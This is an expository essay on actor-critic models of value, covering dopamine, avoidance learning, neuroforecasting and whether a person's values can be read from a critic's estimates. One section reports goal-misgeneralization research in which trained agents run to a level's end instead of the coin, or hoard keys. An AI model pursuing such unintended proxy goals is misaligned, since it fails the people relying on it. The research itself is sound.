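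A learned value estimate can be badly wrong about immediate reward and still reflect what a person cares about, as may be the case when someone refuses an addictive drug. Marge, who was disgusted by frog legs, also misjudged the reward, but she was glad to have been wrong. To tell these cases apart, an observer would need more than the size of the gap between the critic and the reward function.

### Whether the brain has an estimate to read

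The argument so far depends on the brain keeping an estimate that someone could read. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), Hayden and Niv question a closely related assumption. Many neuroscientists think that the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, computes what options are worth on a single scale, a "common currency" that covers apples, money and free time. Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain normally uses such a scale to choose. They focus on the worth of a single item, which is closer to r than to V. But they acknowledge that adding up future rewards of different kinds seems to require a common scale, so their argument could also apply to the critic.

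People can often choose without giving each option a single value. A thirsty person takes an orange over a car, and a person who needs to get to work takes the car, without calculating what either is worth. In laboratory studies where people control which information they see, they tend to compare all the options on one attribute before moving to the next, instead of working out a total for each option. People can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and giving each option one number can't reproduce those preferences.

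A swarm of bees chooses a nest site without any bee working out the site's overall value. Each scout checks only three or four of about twenty relevant features, and checks those poorly. The scouts' signals still correlate weakly with the site's quality. An observer who found this correlation might wrongly conclude that a bee had calculated the overall value. Hayden and Niv think neuroscientists risk the same mistake.

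Neuroscientists have found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex whose activity rises with the worth of an offer. But in the original experiment, the neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. Their activity looks more like a record of which option the animal prefers than of how much each is worth. Since most experiments use only a few options, neurons that encode only the identity of each option could also seem to track worth by chance.

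Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If two cues each predict 0.1 ml of juice, a neuron that encodes worth should respond to the pair as it does to a single cue that predicts 0.2 ml. They knew of nobody who had run this test. The dispute continues, and Sripada defended the idea of a common currency in a 2026 article.

### Learning actions without stored estimates

Hayden and Niv suggest instead that the brain often learns a policy directly. Even the actor-critic scheme does this, because its critic estimates the reward for a situation and not for each action. If four actions give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always chooses a best action, but its strengths no longer show that the second action is better than the first or that the fourth is as good as the third. A planner could recover some of this information by predicting where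 each action leads and using the critic's estimate for that situation, but only for outcomes it can predict.

In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won more often and which of two other options lost less often. When later asked to choose between the worse option of the winning pair and the better option of the losing pair, they tended to choose the one from the losing pair.

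An actor and critic could produce this mistake. Suppose the two options in the winning pair give average rewards of +0.75 and +0.25, and the two in the losing pair give −0.25 and −0.75. If a person tries each option equally often, the critic's estimates approach +0.5 for the winning pair and −0.5 for the losing pair. The average prediction error is then −0.25 for the worse winning option and +0.25 for the better losing option, so the actor comes to favour the losing option. Someone reading only the actor would rank these two options in the wrong order, although the critic would still show that the winning pair is better overall.

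Another group of models leaves reward out of habits altogether. *Habits without values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) describes a model of this kind, in which repeating an action in a situation strengthens the habit whatever the result. This can explain why people and animals keep up a habit after they stop wanting its outcome.

Bennett, Niv and Langdon made a broader case in 2021 for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. Supporters argue that these methods explain most of the behaviour researchers had attributed to value estimates, and with fewer assumptions.

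Fox and Loewenstein reply that policy-gradient methods do not need stored values to act but do need them to learn. Their evidence is the equation for improving a policy:

∇J(θ) = E[Q^π(s, a) ∇ ln π(a|s, θ)]

J(θ) is the policy's expected total reward, and Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s under that policy. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, replaces Q with the discounted reward the agent collected from that action onward.

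If the child walks up to the stove and then burns herself, the immediate reward for walking is 0, so learning from that alone would never discourage her from approaching. The discounted total is 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9, which does discourage her. Immediate reward and value are the same in tasks where each choice is rewarded at once and has no later consequences. Experimenters often use such tasks, and Fox and Loewenstein suspect that this has led some people to think policy-gradient methods learn from immediate reward.

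Fox and Loewenstein's argument makes it difficult to remove evaluation from learning, but it doesn't show that learning leaves an evaluation that can be read afterwards. In REINFORCE, the estimate is "volatile", meaning that the agent uses it for an update and does not keep it, so a later observer would find only the policy. They also stress that the standard definition of value depends on assumptions, such as indifference to risk and a constant discount rate, that may be false of real animals. They recommend studying what kind of evaluation the brain uses, rather than only whether it represents value in the classical sense.

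### Dopamine signals that carry no value

Experiments on mice support part of the value-free account. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, responded to movement but hardly at all to reward. The response shrank as the mice learned to make the same movement after the same sound, and grew when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Making the reward larger or smaller than expected had no significant effect on this response.

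This is consistent with an action prediction error, the difference between the action taken and how strongly the situation predicted it. The researchers then used light to trigger dopamine release in this region as the mice made one of the two choices. The mice made that choice more often over the session, although the stimulation did not bias the choice on the trial when it occurred. The mice neither sought out nor avoided places where they received the stimulation, which suggests that it was not rewarding in itself.

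In a computer model by Greenstreet and colleagues, a learner with only this signal never mastered the task, because it kept repeating its initially random choices. A learner that combined the signal with an ordinary actor and critic learned faster than one with the actor and critic alone. Control then shifted to the repetition system, while the critic kept its estimates of reward. If mice work this way, an expert mouse acts on a habit that contains no estimate of reward, but the estimate still exists elsewhere in the brain. The researchers note that such habits still reflect reward indirectly, since the animal first repeated those actions to get it.

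Other results make dopamine harder to interpret as a readout of the critic. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues and, later, rewards. Some dopamine activity in the absence of physical or social rewards may therefore reflect only surprise about what comes next, though Herd takes such activity as a sign that the critic also works on abstract things.

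### Forecasting a crowd from brain activity

Brain activity can nevertheless contain useful information that choices do not. In neuroforecasting, researchers use a small group's brain activity to forecast what a much larger group will do. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, scanned 30 people as they decided whether to help fund 36 documentary films on Kickstarter. The decisions involved real money, because the researchers picked one at random and carried it out. Half the films later reached their funding targets.

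Genevsky and colleagues found that activity in the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex predicted whether a participant would fund a film. Accumbens activity also forecast which films would succeed online weeks later, but medial prefrontal activity and the participants' own choices did not. They found the same pattern in a second study with 32 people.

Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, tested data from two earlier scanning studies against new online samples. In a crowdfunding experiment with 2,956 online participants, activity in the two brain regions accounted for 25% of the variation in the online choices, while the laboratory group's choices accounted for 10%. In a video experiment with 992 online participants, brain activity accounted for 22% and the laboratory group's choices for less than 1%. In both experiments,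 only accumbens activity made a significant contribution.

The crowdfunding experiment also showed when choices fail. The laboratory group's choices forecast those of the online participants who were most like them demographically, but not of those who were least like them. Accumbens activity forecast both. To explain this, Genevsky and colleagues divide the worth of an option o to a person i into two parts:

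U_io = V_ao + V_io

V_ao is the part of the value estimate that people share, and V_io is the part particular to the individual. The proposal is that accumbens activity mostly reflects the shared part, an early emotional response, while the medial prefrontal cortex adds more individual considerations. In line with this, accumbens responses were significantly correlated across participants, while medial prefrontal responses were not.

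This explanation weakens neuroforecasting as evidence about an individual's values. If accumbens activity forecasts crowds well because it leaves out individual considerations, it also leaves out much of what distinguishes one person's values from another's. A man might be thrilled by a film but not fund it because he is saving for his daughter's wedding. His excitement may help forecast the film's success, but his decision is a better guide to what he cares about.

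### Artificial agents whose actor and critic disagree

Researchers can read an artificial agent's critic directly and compare it with what the agent does. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent's only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

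Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. To find out whether the actor had learned the same goal as the critic, the researchers replaced the end wall with one that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through.

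An observer would therefore have inferred a different goal from each part: the coin from the reward function, the wall from the critic, and moving right from the actor. All three goals had led to the same behaviour in training, so the rewards would not have revealed the difference. The agent had no planner, so the critic trained the actor but did not help choose its moves. An agent that chose by comparing imagined outcomes, as in Herd's and Byrnes's accounts, might well have stopped at the wall, but would still have had no reason to go for the coin.

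More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly increased how often agents went for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also showed that an agent can learn to pursue a means as if it were an end. In their game Keys and Chests, the agent got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. They trained it on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of the keys.

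*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the intended reward for this game with one that also rewards collecting keys. On most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two rewards lead to similar behaviour. On levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, rewarding key collection usually leads to long detours for keys. An observer who watched the agent only on levels with few keys would have little evidence about whether it treated keys as a means or an end.

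## How learned avoidance separates from reward, step by step

In CoinRun, the actor and the critic came to have different goals because the training levels hardly ever separated the coin from the wall. Learned avoidance can make the two diverge without any such coincidence, as a result of its own success. Learned avoidance is any acquired action that prevents an unpleasant event. In a typical experiment, a light comes on in an animal's box and a shock follows a few seconds later, unless the animal first jumps over a barrier to the other side. Once it has learned to jump in time, it gets no more shocks.

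It is hard to say what rewards the jump, because an animal normally gets no shock, including while it is scratching itself or asleep. In *Safety out of control*, Lloyd and Dayan (2016) call this perhaps the oldest puzzle about learning from unpleasant events: how can something that does not happen reinforce an action?

Early psychologists treated avoidance as a Pavlovian reflex. Vladimir Bekhterev's dogs flexed a leg at a signal that had preceded a shock, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at the metronome. But flexing the leg cancelled the shock, whereas salivating has no effect on whether food arrives, which suggests that Bekhterev's dogs were learning from the consequences of their actions. According to *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015), the behaviourists who dominated psychology at the time could not accept the obvious explanation, that the dogs flexed to prevent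 the shock, because it made an event that had not occurred the cause of behaviour.

### Mowrer's two factors

In Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory, proposed in 1947, the animal comes to fear the light through Pavlovian conditioning. Jumping then turns off the light or takes the animal away from it, and the relief from fear is the reward that reinforces the jump. For Mowrer, the animal is escaping a frightening light that is present, and the missing shock is only a by-product.

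The theory had a lasting influence on the treatment of anxiety. Therapists often keep patients in a feared situation until their anxiety has fallen, reasoning that leaving while still afraid would reward patients for leaving. Krypotos and colleagues cite evidence that patients improve about equally whether their fear is high or low when the session ends.

The main difficulty for two-factor theory is explaining why animals keep jumping after they have learned to avoid the shock. On each successful jump, the animal sees the light but gets no shock, and repeatedly presenting a signal without a shock is the standard way to extinguish a learned fear. After enough jumps the fear should fade, and the jumping should fade too because there is no fear left to relieve. If the shock is still connected, the animal should eventually stay too long, get a shock and learn the fear again. If the experimenter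 has disconnected it, the jumping should die out, but dogs in a well-known 1953 experiment kept jumping long after the shocks had ended.

Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, which accompanies a textbook on learning, notes that the strength of avoidance also doesn't match how afraid an animal looks. Defenders of two-factor theory replied that fear is a central state or an expectation, which need not show in the animal's outward reactions. This could explain why an animal calmly avoids a shock, but an expectation of shock should also fade if the light keeps coming on and no shock follows.

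### A light, a shock and a jump

In 2010, Tiago Maia argued that the actor-critic model keeps Mowrer's central ideas and avoids his failed prediction. Fear conditioning becomes the critic's learning of a negative estimate for the light. *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* likewise describes models that treat conditioned fear as a learned value attached to a situation. The actor learns the jump from positive prediction errors. The animal needs the negative estimate only while it is learning to jump, whereas Mowrer's theory requires fear at every jump.

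A small example shows how this works. At the light, the animal can stay, which brings a shock and a reward of −1, or jump, which brings 0. Either action ends the trial, so there is no future reward to add, and the prediction error is simply

δ = r − V(light)

The actor stores a preference for each action, a number that makes the action more likely the higher it is. All values and preferences start at 0, and γ is 1. Both learning rates are 0.5, so after each trial the critic adds half of δ to V(light) and the actor adds half of δ to its preference for the action taken. The policy rule given earlier would also move the other preference in the opposite direction, but neither rule changes anything when δ is zero. Suppose the animal stays on the first two trials and jumps on every trial after that.

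| Trial | Action | Reward | δ | V(light) afterwards | Preference for staying | Preference for jumping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | stay | −1 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | jump | 0 | +0.75 | −0.375 | −0.75 | 0.375 |
| 4 | jump | 0 | +0.375 | −0.19 | −0.75 | 0.56 |
| 5 | jump | 0 | +0.19 | −0.09 | −0.75 | 0.66 |
| 6 | jump | 0 | +0.09 | −0.05 | −0.75 | 0.70 |
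| many more | jump | 0 | near 0 | near 0 | −0.75 | near 0.75 |

The third trial resolves the old puzzle of how the absence of a shock can reinforce an action. The animal receives a reward of 0, the same as when it is asleep, but the critic's estimate was −0.75, so the error is +0.75 and the jump becomes more likely. This happens only where the animal has learned to expect a shock.

The same trial shows that a positive prediction error is weak evidence of what an animal likes. The animal never receives a reward above 0 in this example, and jumping only spares it pain. Lloyd and Dayan draw a similar distinction between a situation that is better and one that is good. An observer who measured only the error could wrongly conclude that the animal had received unexpected food.

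As the animal keeps jumping, V(light) returns to 0 and the errors shrink. This is the fading of fear that was a problem for Mowrer's theory. The preferences do not fade, because smaller errors only make them change by smaller amounts. Since the two learning rates are equal, V(light) always equals the sum of the two preferences, so when it is back at 0, the preference for jumping has risen by exactly as much as the preference for staying has fallen.

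### What each part contains after long avoidance

Suppose the animal has jumped a few hundred times and the shock is still connected. The critic's estimate for the light is now practically 0, the same as its estimate for a bell that has never preceded anything. This estimate is correct, because no shock arrives under the animal's current policy. But someone who could read only the critic would have no reason to think the light more dangerous than the bell.

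The innate reward function would not help this observer either, because it has always assigned −1 to shocks but has no entry for lights. Of the three, only the policy distinguishes the light from the bell. Its two preferences differ by 1.5 at the light and are equal at the bell.

If the experimenter now disconnects the shock, the critic's estimate of 0 becomes correct for staying as well as jumping, but the preferences still favour jumping by 1.5. Someone reading the critic would therefore have missed the danger while the shock was connected, and someone reading the policy would still infer a danger after it was disconnected.

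Real animals are not perfectly consistent, so sooner or later this one will stay when the light comes on. No shock follows, so r = 0. V(light) is also 0, so δ = 0 − 0 = 0 and neither preference changes. The animal could stay a thousand times without becoming more willing to stay, because the critic already predicts an outcome of 0. The preference of −0.75 came from errors that the critic's estimate has since cancelled out, and the actor has no other signal that could correct it.

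If the learner slips and stays while the shock is still connected, δ = −1, which lowers V(light) to −0.5 and the preference for staying to −1.25. The jumps that follow bring V(light) back to 0 and raise the preference for jumping to 1.25, so one mistake widens the gap between the two preferences from 1.5 to 2.5. A slip after the shock has been disconnected doesn't change the gap at all, even though it shows that the danger has gone.

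### Learners that store a value for each action

Other learners store a value Q for each action in each situation and choose by comparing these values, without a separate actor. *Value generalization in human avoidance learning* models people's avoidance this way, with separate values for avoiding and not avoiding. Outcomes are coded as 0 for no harm and −1 for a shock or the loss of money.

After two shocks, such a learner has Q(stay) = −0.75, and Q(jump) stays at 0 however often it jumps. Successful jumps don't change Q(stay), so an observer can read the danger from it as long as the shock is connected. If the experimenter disconnects the shock and the learner happens to stay, the error is 0 − (−0.75) = +0.75, and Q(stay) rises to −0.375. A second safe stay raises it to −0.19. After enough safe stays, the two values are practically equal, and even a slight penalty for jumping would make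 the learner stop jumping.

The human model adds a learning rate that rises after surprising outcomes and falls after predictable ones. After a long run of uneventful avoidance, the first time a person stays and nothing bad happens might therefore change little, but the surprise would make later safe stays count for more.

This learner can also go on avoiding a shock that no longer exists if it never stays to find out. Martin Seligman and James Johnston explained persistent avoidance in a similar way in 1973. In their cognitive theory, the animal expects a shock if it does not respond and no shock if it does. As long as it keeps responding successfully, it never tests the first expectation. The actor-critic learner in the example is more persistent, since it keeps avoiding even after it has tested the situation and found it safe.

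### What the result depends on

The example assumes a separate actor whose preferences last until a prediction error changes them. Lloyd and Dayan report some evidence that brains separate the actor's learning from the critic's. Animals given drugs that block D2 receptors, one type of dopamine receptor, can still learn to fear a signal but have trouble learning to avoid the shock. This suggests that the drugs disrupt the actor's learning but not the critic's. However, the drugs may also make animals freeze, which could prevent them from jumping even if their learning were intact.

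Even in a model with a separate actor, preferences might fade by themselves. Myers, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model*, simulated rats that press a lever to prevent shocks. Their actor moves the preference for an action towards the latest prediction error instead of adding up all the errors so far:

new preference = old preference + ε(δ − old preference)

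If δ is 0, this rule shrinks the preference slightly each time the animal uses the action. At ε = 0.005, the learning rate that best fitted their ordinary laboratory rats, about 140 responses with zero error would halve the preference. Avoidance would then slowly weaken with practice, even if the danger remained. A mechanism that strengthens whatever an animal repeats, like the one Greenstreet and colleagues proposed for mice, would have the opposite effect and could make the jump more durable.

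The critic's estimate must also return to 0. How much the animal can relearn after the experimenter disconnects the shock depends on how much of the negative estimate is left, and less is left the longer the animal has successfully avoided the shock. If the experimenter disconnects the shock immediately after trial 2, V(light) is −0.75, and a run of safe stays could bring the preference for staying back to 0. After trial 6, V(light) is about −0.05, and the same run could raise that preference only from −0.75 to about −0.70.

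If each jump has a reward of −0.1 for the effort, V(light) never reaches 0. The critic's estimate settles at −0.1, and the preference for jumping at 0.65. A safe stay then gives a small positive error, and the next jumps give small negative ones. Each isolated stay, together with the jumps that follow it, narrows the gap of 1.4 by 0.1, so about fourteen such stays would close it. Jumping over a barrier surely takes a real animal some effort, so the permanent avoidance in the table is a limiting case.

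A real animal passes through several moments between the light and the shock, whereas the example treats the light as a single moment. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulation in which the agent can jump at any of several steps. An agent that jumps at the first step rarely experiences the later ones, so the critic's estimates for them remain negative. An observer would therefore find no sign of the danger in the critic's estimate for the start of the warning, but would still find it in the estimates for a few seconds later.

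These leftover estimates also let the agent unlearn avoidance. Occasionally it jumps late, passes through one of the later steps without harm, and raises the estimate for that step. This makes it wait longer before jumping on later trials, until it stops jumping altogether. Moutoussis and colleagues report the same gradual decline in rodents, which stopped making timely avoidance responses only after about 270 trials without a shock.

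Unlike the single-moment example, the simulation also explains why exposure with response prevention reduces avoidance. In this treatment, a patient enters a feared situation and refrains from the usual protective behaviour. In the example, blocking the jump after the critic's estimate had returned to 0 would change nothing, because each safe stay would produce an error of zero. In the simulation, blocking the jump forces the agent through the later steps, where the estimates are still negative, and safe passage raises them. The estimates need not return to 0, as long as they rise far enough for the agent to start learning from its own experience again.

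Fear may persist in people too. In *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, participants still rated the danger signal as more dangerous than the safe one after as many as twelve presentations without a shock. The researchers think this remaining fear may have been enough to bring avoidance back. If so, the result does not show that avoidance can survive without fear.

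A brain might also benefit from permanently keeping the critic's negative estimate. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* reports simulations of a learner that keeps a separate fear memory instead of relying only on a signal that combines rewards and punishments. In a combined signal, later gains can cancel early losses. The separate memory made exploration safer while keeping it efficient. An observer could still find the danger in this learner's fear memory after the combined estimate had returned to 0.

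Model-based evaluation changes the result in yet another way. An animal that believes staying leads to a shock can imagine the shock, judge it bad and jump, without any stored preference. It can also revise the belief after a single safe stay. Moutoussis and colleagues show this with Bayes' rule. Let p be the probability the learner gives to the situation being harmless, and q the chance that a dangerous situation happens to cause no harm on one occasion. After a safe experience, the probability becomes

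p / (p + q(1 − p))

which is higher than p as long as p and q are both strictly between 0 and 1. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, one safe stay raises it to 0.33 and a second to 0.5. On this account, avoidance can slow the correction of a false belief but cannot make the belief stronger.

People's fears sometimes grow without anything bad happening, and Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that near misses may be responsible. Susie, a socially anxious patient in their paper, might leave a café where nobody mocked her and conclude that she had narrowly escaped. She would be ignoring the possibility that the café was harmless, which amounts to setting p to 0, after which no amount of safe experience can raise p.

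Lloyd and Dayan cite experiments in which rats and people changed their avoidance after the unpleasant event was made more or less unpleasant, so at least some avoidance is model-based. They also criticize actor-critic accounts for largely ignoring innate defences and an animal's sense of whether it can control what happens. A frightened animal may run without having learned to prefer running. An animal that has endured inescapable shocks may later fail to try escaping when it can. If it stays at every light, its V(light) falls towards −1 while it shows no avoidance, which is the reverse of the separation in the table.

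### Refusing heroin without ever having tried it

The commenter on *Human preferences as RL critic values* pointed out that a person can act and plan without any preference for heroin, but the animal example can't explain how someone comes to avoid a drug they have never taken. The animal had to stay and get a shock at least once before its critic gave any negative value. A person who has never taken heroin has experienced nothing equivalent to that shock, so the same model would leave their preferences for taking and refusing it at 0.

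Krypotos and colleagues describe other ways people acquire avoidance, such as watching another person being afraid or hearing that something is dangerous. People also generalize avoidance through categories they have learned. In one experiment, participants learned to sort arbitrary stimuli into two groups, and the researchers then paired one stimulus from the first group with shocks. Participants learned to prevent those shocks by pressing a button. They then also pressed it more often for other members of the first group than for members of the second, even though those other members had never preceded a shock.

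*Safe From Harm* reports an experiment that directly compared learned, instructed and derived avoidance. Some participants had to try different keys to find the one that cancelled a shock. Others also saw a coloured circle that had not been used in the earlier conditioning, and the researchers told them which key to press when it appeared.

A warning about heroin works like that instruction, and seeing an acquaintance decline works like watching someone else's fear. A person who has learned to avoid dangerous drugs may treat heroin as one of them. To represent any of this, the model would need beliefs that other people can change, a way to learn from imagined outcomes, or preferences that carry over from one situation to similar ones.

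The two kinds of avoidance also differ in the effect of a lapse. An animal that stays after the shock has gone learns nothing, whereas a first dose of heroin would probably train the actor to choose the drug again.

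## Experiments in which avoidance, fear and reward come apart

The example of the light and the jump implies that an animal's fear of the light should fade with successful jumps, but that the animal should keep jumping. Psychologists had evidence for both effects decades before anyone applied the actor-critic model to avoidance. Other experiments found separations that the example does not cover. In one, rats worked for a food they had come to dislike, and in another, rats rushed towards a signal for something they had only ever found disgusting.

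### Dogs that went on jumping

In a 1953 experiment, Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne used intense shocks to teach dogs to jump across a barrier when a buzzer sounded. As Krypotos and colleagues describe it, the researchers then sounded the buzzer repeatedly without any shock, which normally reduces fear. The dogs kept jumping long after the shocks had stopped. The researchers also tried blocking the jump with a sheet of glass, so that the dogs had to stay and find out that no shock came. Some dogs still jumped again once the glass was removed.

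The dogs' policy alone would suggest that the buzzer still meant danger. The common conclusion that the dogs jumped without fear is less secure, because it assumes that the buzzer no longer frightened them. Testing that assumption requires a measure of fear that does not depend on the jumping.

In 1963, Kamin, C. J. Brimer and A. H. Black taught rats to avoid a shock when a signal came on. They stopped training each group after 1, 3, 9 or 27 successful avoidances in a row, then presented the signal while the rats were pressing a lever for food. A frightened rat stops pressing, so the drop in pressing indicates how much it fears the signal. The signal disrupted pressing less in the rats trained to 27 avoidances than in those trained to 9, although the rats trained to 27 had practised avoiding for longer.

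This matches the example, where the critic's estimate returns towards zero while the preference for jumping persists. But the experiment shows only that fear declined, so a defender of Mowrer could still say that the remaining fear was enough to motivate the rats.

How long avoidance lasts without shocks also varies a good deal. *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* summarizes later studies with weaker shocks, in which rats eventually stopped avoiding, and stopped sooner if the experimenters had blocked the response for a while. The rodents that Moutoussis and colleagues discuss also eventually stopped. Solomon's dogs therefore seem to be an extreme case, and a model whose actor never loses a preference would incorrectly predict that most rats keep avoiding.

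Avoidance can outlast fear in rats, even when avoiding means losing food. Bravo-Rivera and colleagues gave hungry rats a choice between pressing a lever for food, at the risk of a shock, and standing on a safe platform where they could not reach the food. The researchers then removed the platform and stopped the shocks. The rats froze more at first, but eventually stopped freezing. When the researchers put the platform back, the rats returned to it, although there were still no shocks and standing there kept them from the food. The extent of this avoidance correlated with activity in the prelimbic cortex and the ventral striatum, but not with activity in two regions closely linked to the extinction of fear.

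### People with a button

Bram Vervliet and Ellen Indekeu adapted this design for people. In each of their two experiments, 20 young adults looked at a picture of an office with a desk lamp. The researchers told them that a blue lamp signalled a shock to the arm and a yellow lamp signalled no shock. Each participant had chosen a shock level that was uncomfortable but not painful. After participants had seen each colour twice, a red button appeared in the picture, and clicking it while the lamp was blue cancelled the shock. On every trial, participants rated the situation as safe, uncertain or dangerous.

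The danger ratings for the blue lamp fell over eight trials with the button. When the researchers then made the button unavailable, the ratings immediately rose sharply. In the first experiment, they returned to about the level they had reached before the button was introduced, and in the second to somewhat below it. No shock had occurred in between that could explain the rise.

An observer who measured fear only while the button was available would have missed this. The simplest version of the actor-critic example does not predict it either, because once the critic's estimate for the signal has returned to zero, blocking the response should not bring fear back. The participants evidently still believed that the blue lamp led to a shock unless they clicked, which fits Seligman and Johnston's cognitive theory. This belief is not surprising, since the experimenters had told them the rule, but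 it means that people can feel little fear during successful avoidance and still have an accurate belief about the danger.

The participants next saw each lamp colour eight or twelve times without shocks and with the button unavailable. Their ratings for the blue lamp gradually fell, though not completely. When they could use the button again, they clicked it less often than before, but still more for blue than for yellow. When the button became unavailable again, the ratings for blue rose above their level at the end of the shock-free trials. Skin conductance, a measure of arousal based on changes in sweating, showed no comparable increase specific to the blue lamp.

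Some of the clicking may happen because a click takes little effort. Suppose a person clicks whenever the chance of a shock, multiplied by how bad the shock would be, exceeds the badness of the effort. If the chance has fallen to 2% and the shock has a badness of 10, the expected harm is 0.2. The person will keep clicking if it takes no effort, but will stop if the effort has a badness of 0.5. Effortless clicks are therefore very weak evidence of how strongly someone fears or dislikes the shock. But low effort can't explain the behaviour of Bravo-Rivera's rats, which gave up food to avoid the shock.

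Across both experiments, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about general anxiety made more unnecessary clicks for the safe yellow lamp (a correlation of 0.35), but their scores did not predict how often they clicked for the blue one. Almost anyone would click to cancel a real shock, so those clicks don't distinguish anxious people from calm ones. After the shock-free trials, the correlation for the yellow lamp disappeared.

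The review *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* gives two explanations for avoidance that continues after shock-free training. Some animals are still afraid, often because they kept avoiding during that training and so had few chances to learn that the signal was safe. Others are no longer afraid, and their avoidance may have become a habit that depends on different brain circuits. If so, the same behaviour would reflect a lasting expectation of harm in some animals and only a learned policy in others.

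Avoidance doesn't always preserve fear. In *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, López-Moraga, Luyten and Beckers (2024) used the platform task and found that rats lost their fear of a sound about equally well whether or not they had been able to avoid the shock during the original training. This was true whether or not they could use the platform during the shock-free phase. The researchers suggest that avoidance does less harm when it requires a realistic sacrifice.

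Even a complete loss of fear would not show that the brain has lost the association between the signal and the shock. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* (Carpenter, Pinaire and Hofmann, 2019) explains that shock-free training teaches a second meaning of the signal, which suppresses the first without erasing it. The fear can return in a different room, after some time, or after an unexpected shock. Fear measured in a therapist's office could therefore differ from fear measured at the patient's workplace.

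### Avoidance that no consequence has trained

In all these experiments, the subjects first learned to avoid by preventing something unpleasant. Krypotos and colleagues ran an experiment in which participants could not have learned avoidance this way. Participants saw pictures of two geometrical objects, one always followed by a shock and the other never. The researchers then detached the shock electrodes and had participants make symbolic approach or avoidance responses to the pictures in a reaction-time task. These responses did not affect how long a picture stayed on the screen. Participants were still faster when they avoided the object that had preceded shocks and approached the other one than when they did the reverse.

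In the actor-critic example, an animal has to jump and be spared before its actor prefers jumping. Here, a tendency to avoid seems to have come directly from the learned link between an object and a shock. An observer who saw this tendency could not assume that it had ever protected the person from anything.

### A warning signal that comes to mean safety

*On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* (Oleson and Cheer, 2013) describes an experiment in which a light came on 2 seconds before a rat received a series of foot shocks. Pressing a lever in those 2 seconds prevented the shocks and began 20 seconds of safety, marked by a tone. Once the rats were avoiding the shocks on about half the trials, the researchers measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum.

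Dopamine rose when the light came on in trials where the rat went on to avoid the shock. In trials where the rat failed to avoid it, dopamine release stopped when the light came on, and the rat hesitated as if frozen by fear. The size of the rise predicted whether the rat would press in time. Oleson and Cheer propose that the light first signals a shock, but with practice becomes the earliest sign of the safety that follows a successful press.

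The rise in dopamine is better explained by what the rat expects to follow the light, including the result of its own next action, than by the rat liking the light. Since a value estimate depends on the current policy, the same light can have a high estimated value when the rat is about to press and a low one when it is not. The recordings alone can't show whether the rise helps cause the press or only reflects the expectation that it will succeed. But drugs that block dopamine receptors disrupt avoidance and have little effect on escape from a shock that has already begun, which suggests that dopamine does help cause the press.

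Oleson and Cheer also describe an experiment by Darvas and colleagues on animals that lacked dopamine except in regions where the researchers had restored it. The animals needed dopamine in both the striatum and the amygdala, a region central to learned fear, to learn avoidance. Once they had learned it, they needed dopamine only in the striatum to keep it up. This agrees with the results of Kamin, Brimer and Black, since a trained animal seems to need less of the brain's fear system than one still learning.

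### Rats that worked for a food they had come to dislike

In 1991, Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson found the opposite case, an aversion that did not show in behaviour. They taught rats to press a lever for a food, then made the rats ill so that they developed an aversion to that food. In the later test, the lever delivered no food, so the rats could not learn anything new by pressing it. Rats that had tasted the food again between the illness and the test pressed less, but the others kept pressing as though the food were still worth having.

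The rats must have been pressing partly because they expected the food and valued it, and the value they assigned to it was out of date. If the pressing were only a habit stored in the policy, tasting the food elsewhere, without pressing anything, should not have weakened it.

An animal learns how much an outcome such as food is worth as a goal by experiencing it in its current condition, a process psychologists call incentive learning. In an invented example, a rat assigns a food a worth of +4. After an illness, the food's taste would produce a reward of −6, but the rat has not tasted it yet. If pressing a lever reliably brings the food, the rat still gives pressing a value of 1 × 4 = 4. One unpleasant taste then lowers the worth of the food, and the rat has less reason to press even though its belief about what the lever does is unchanged.

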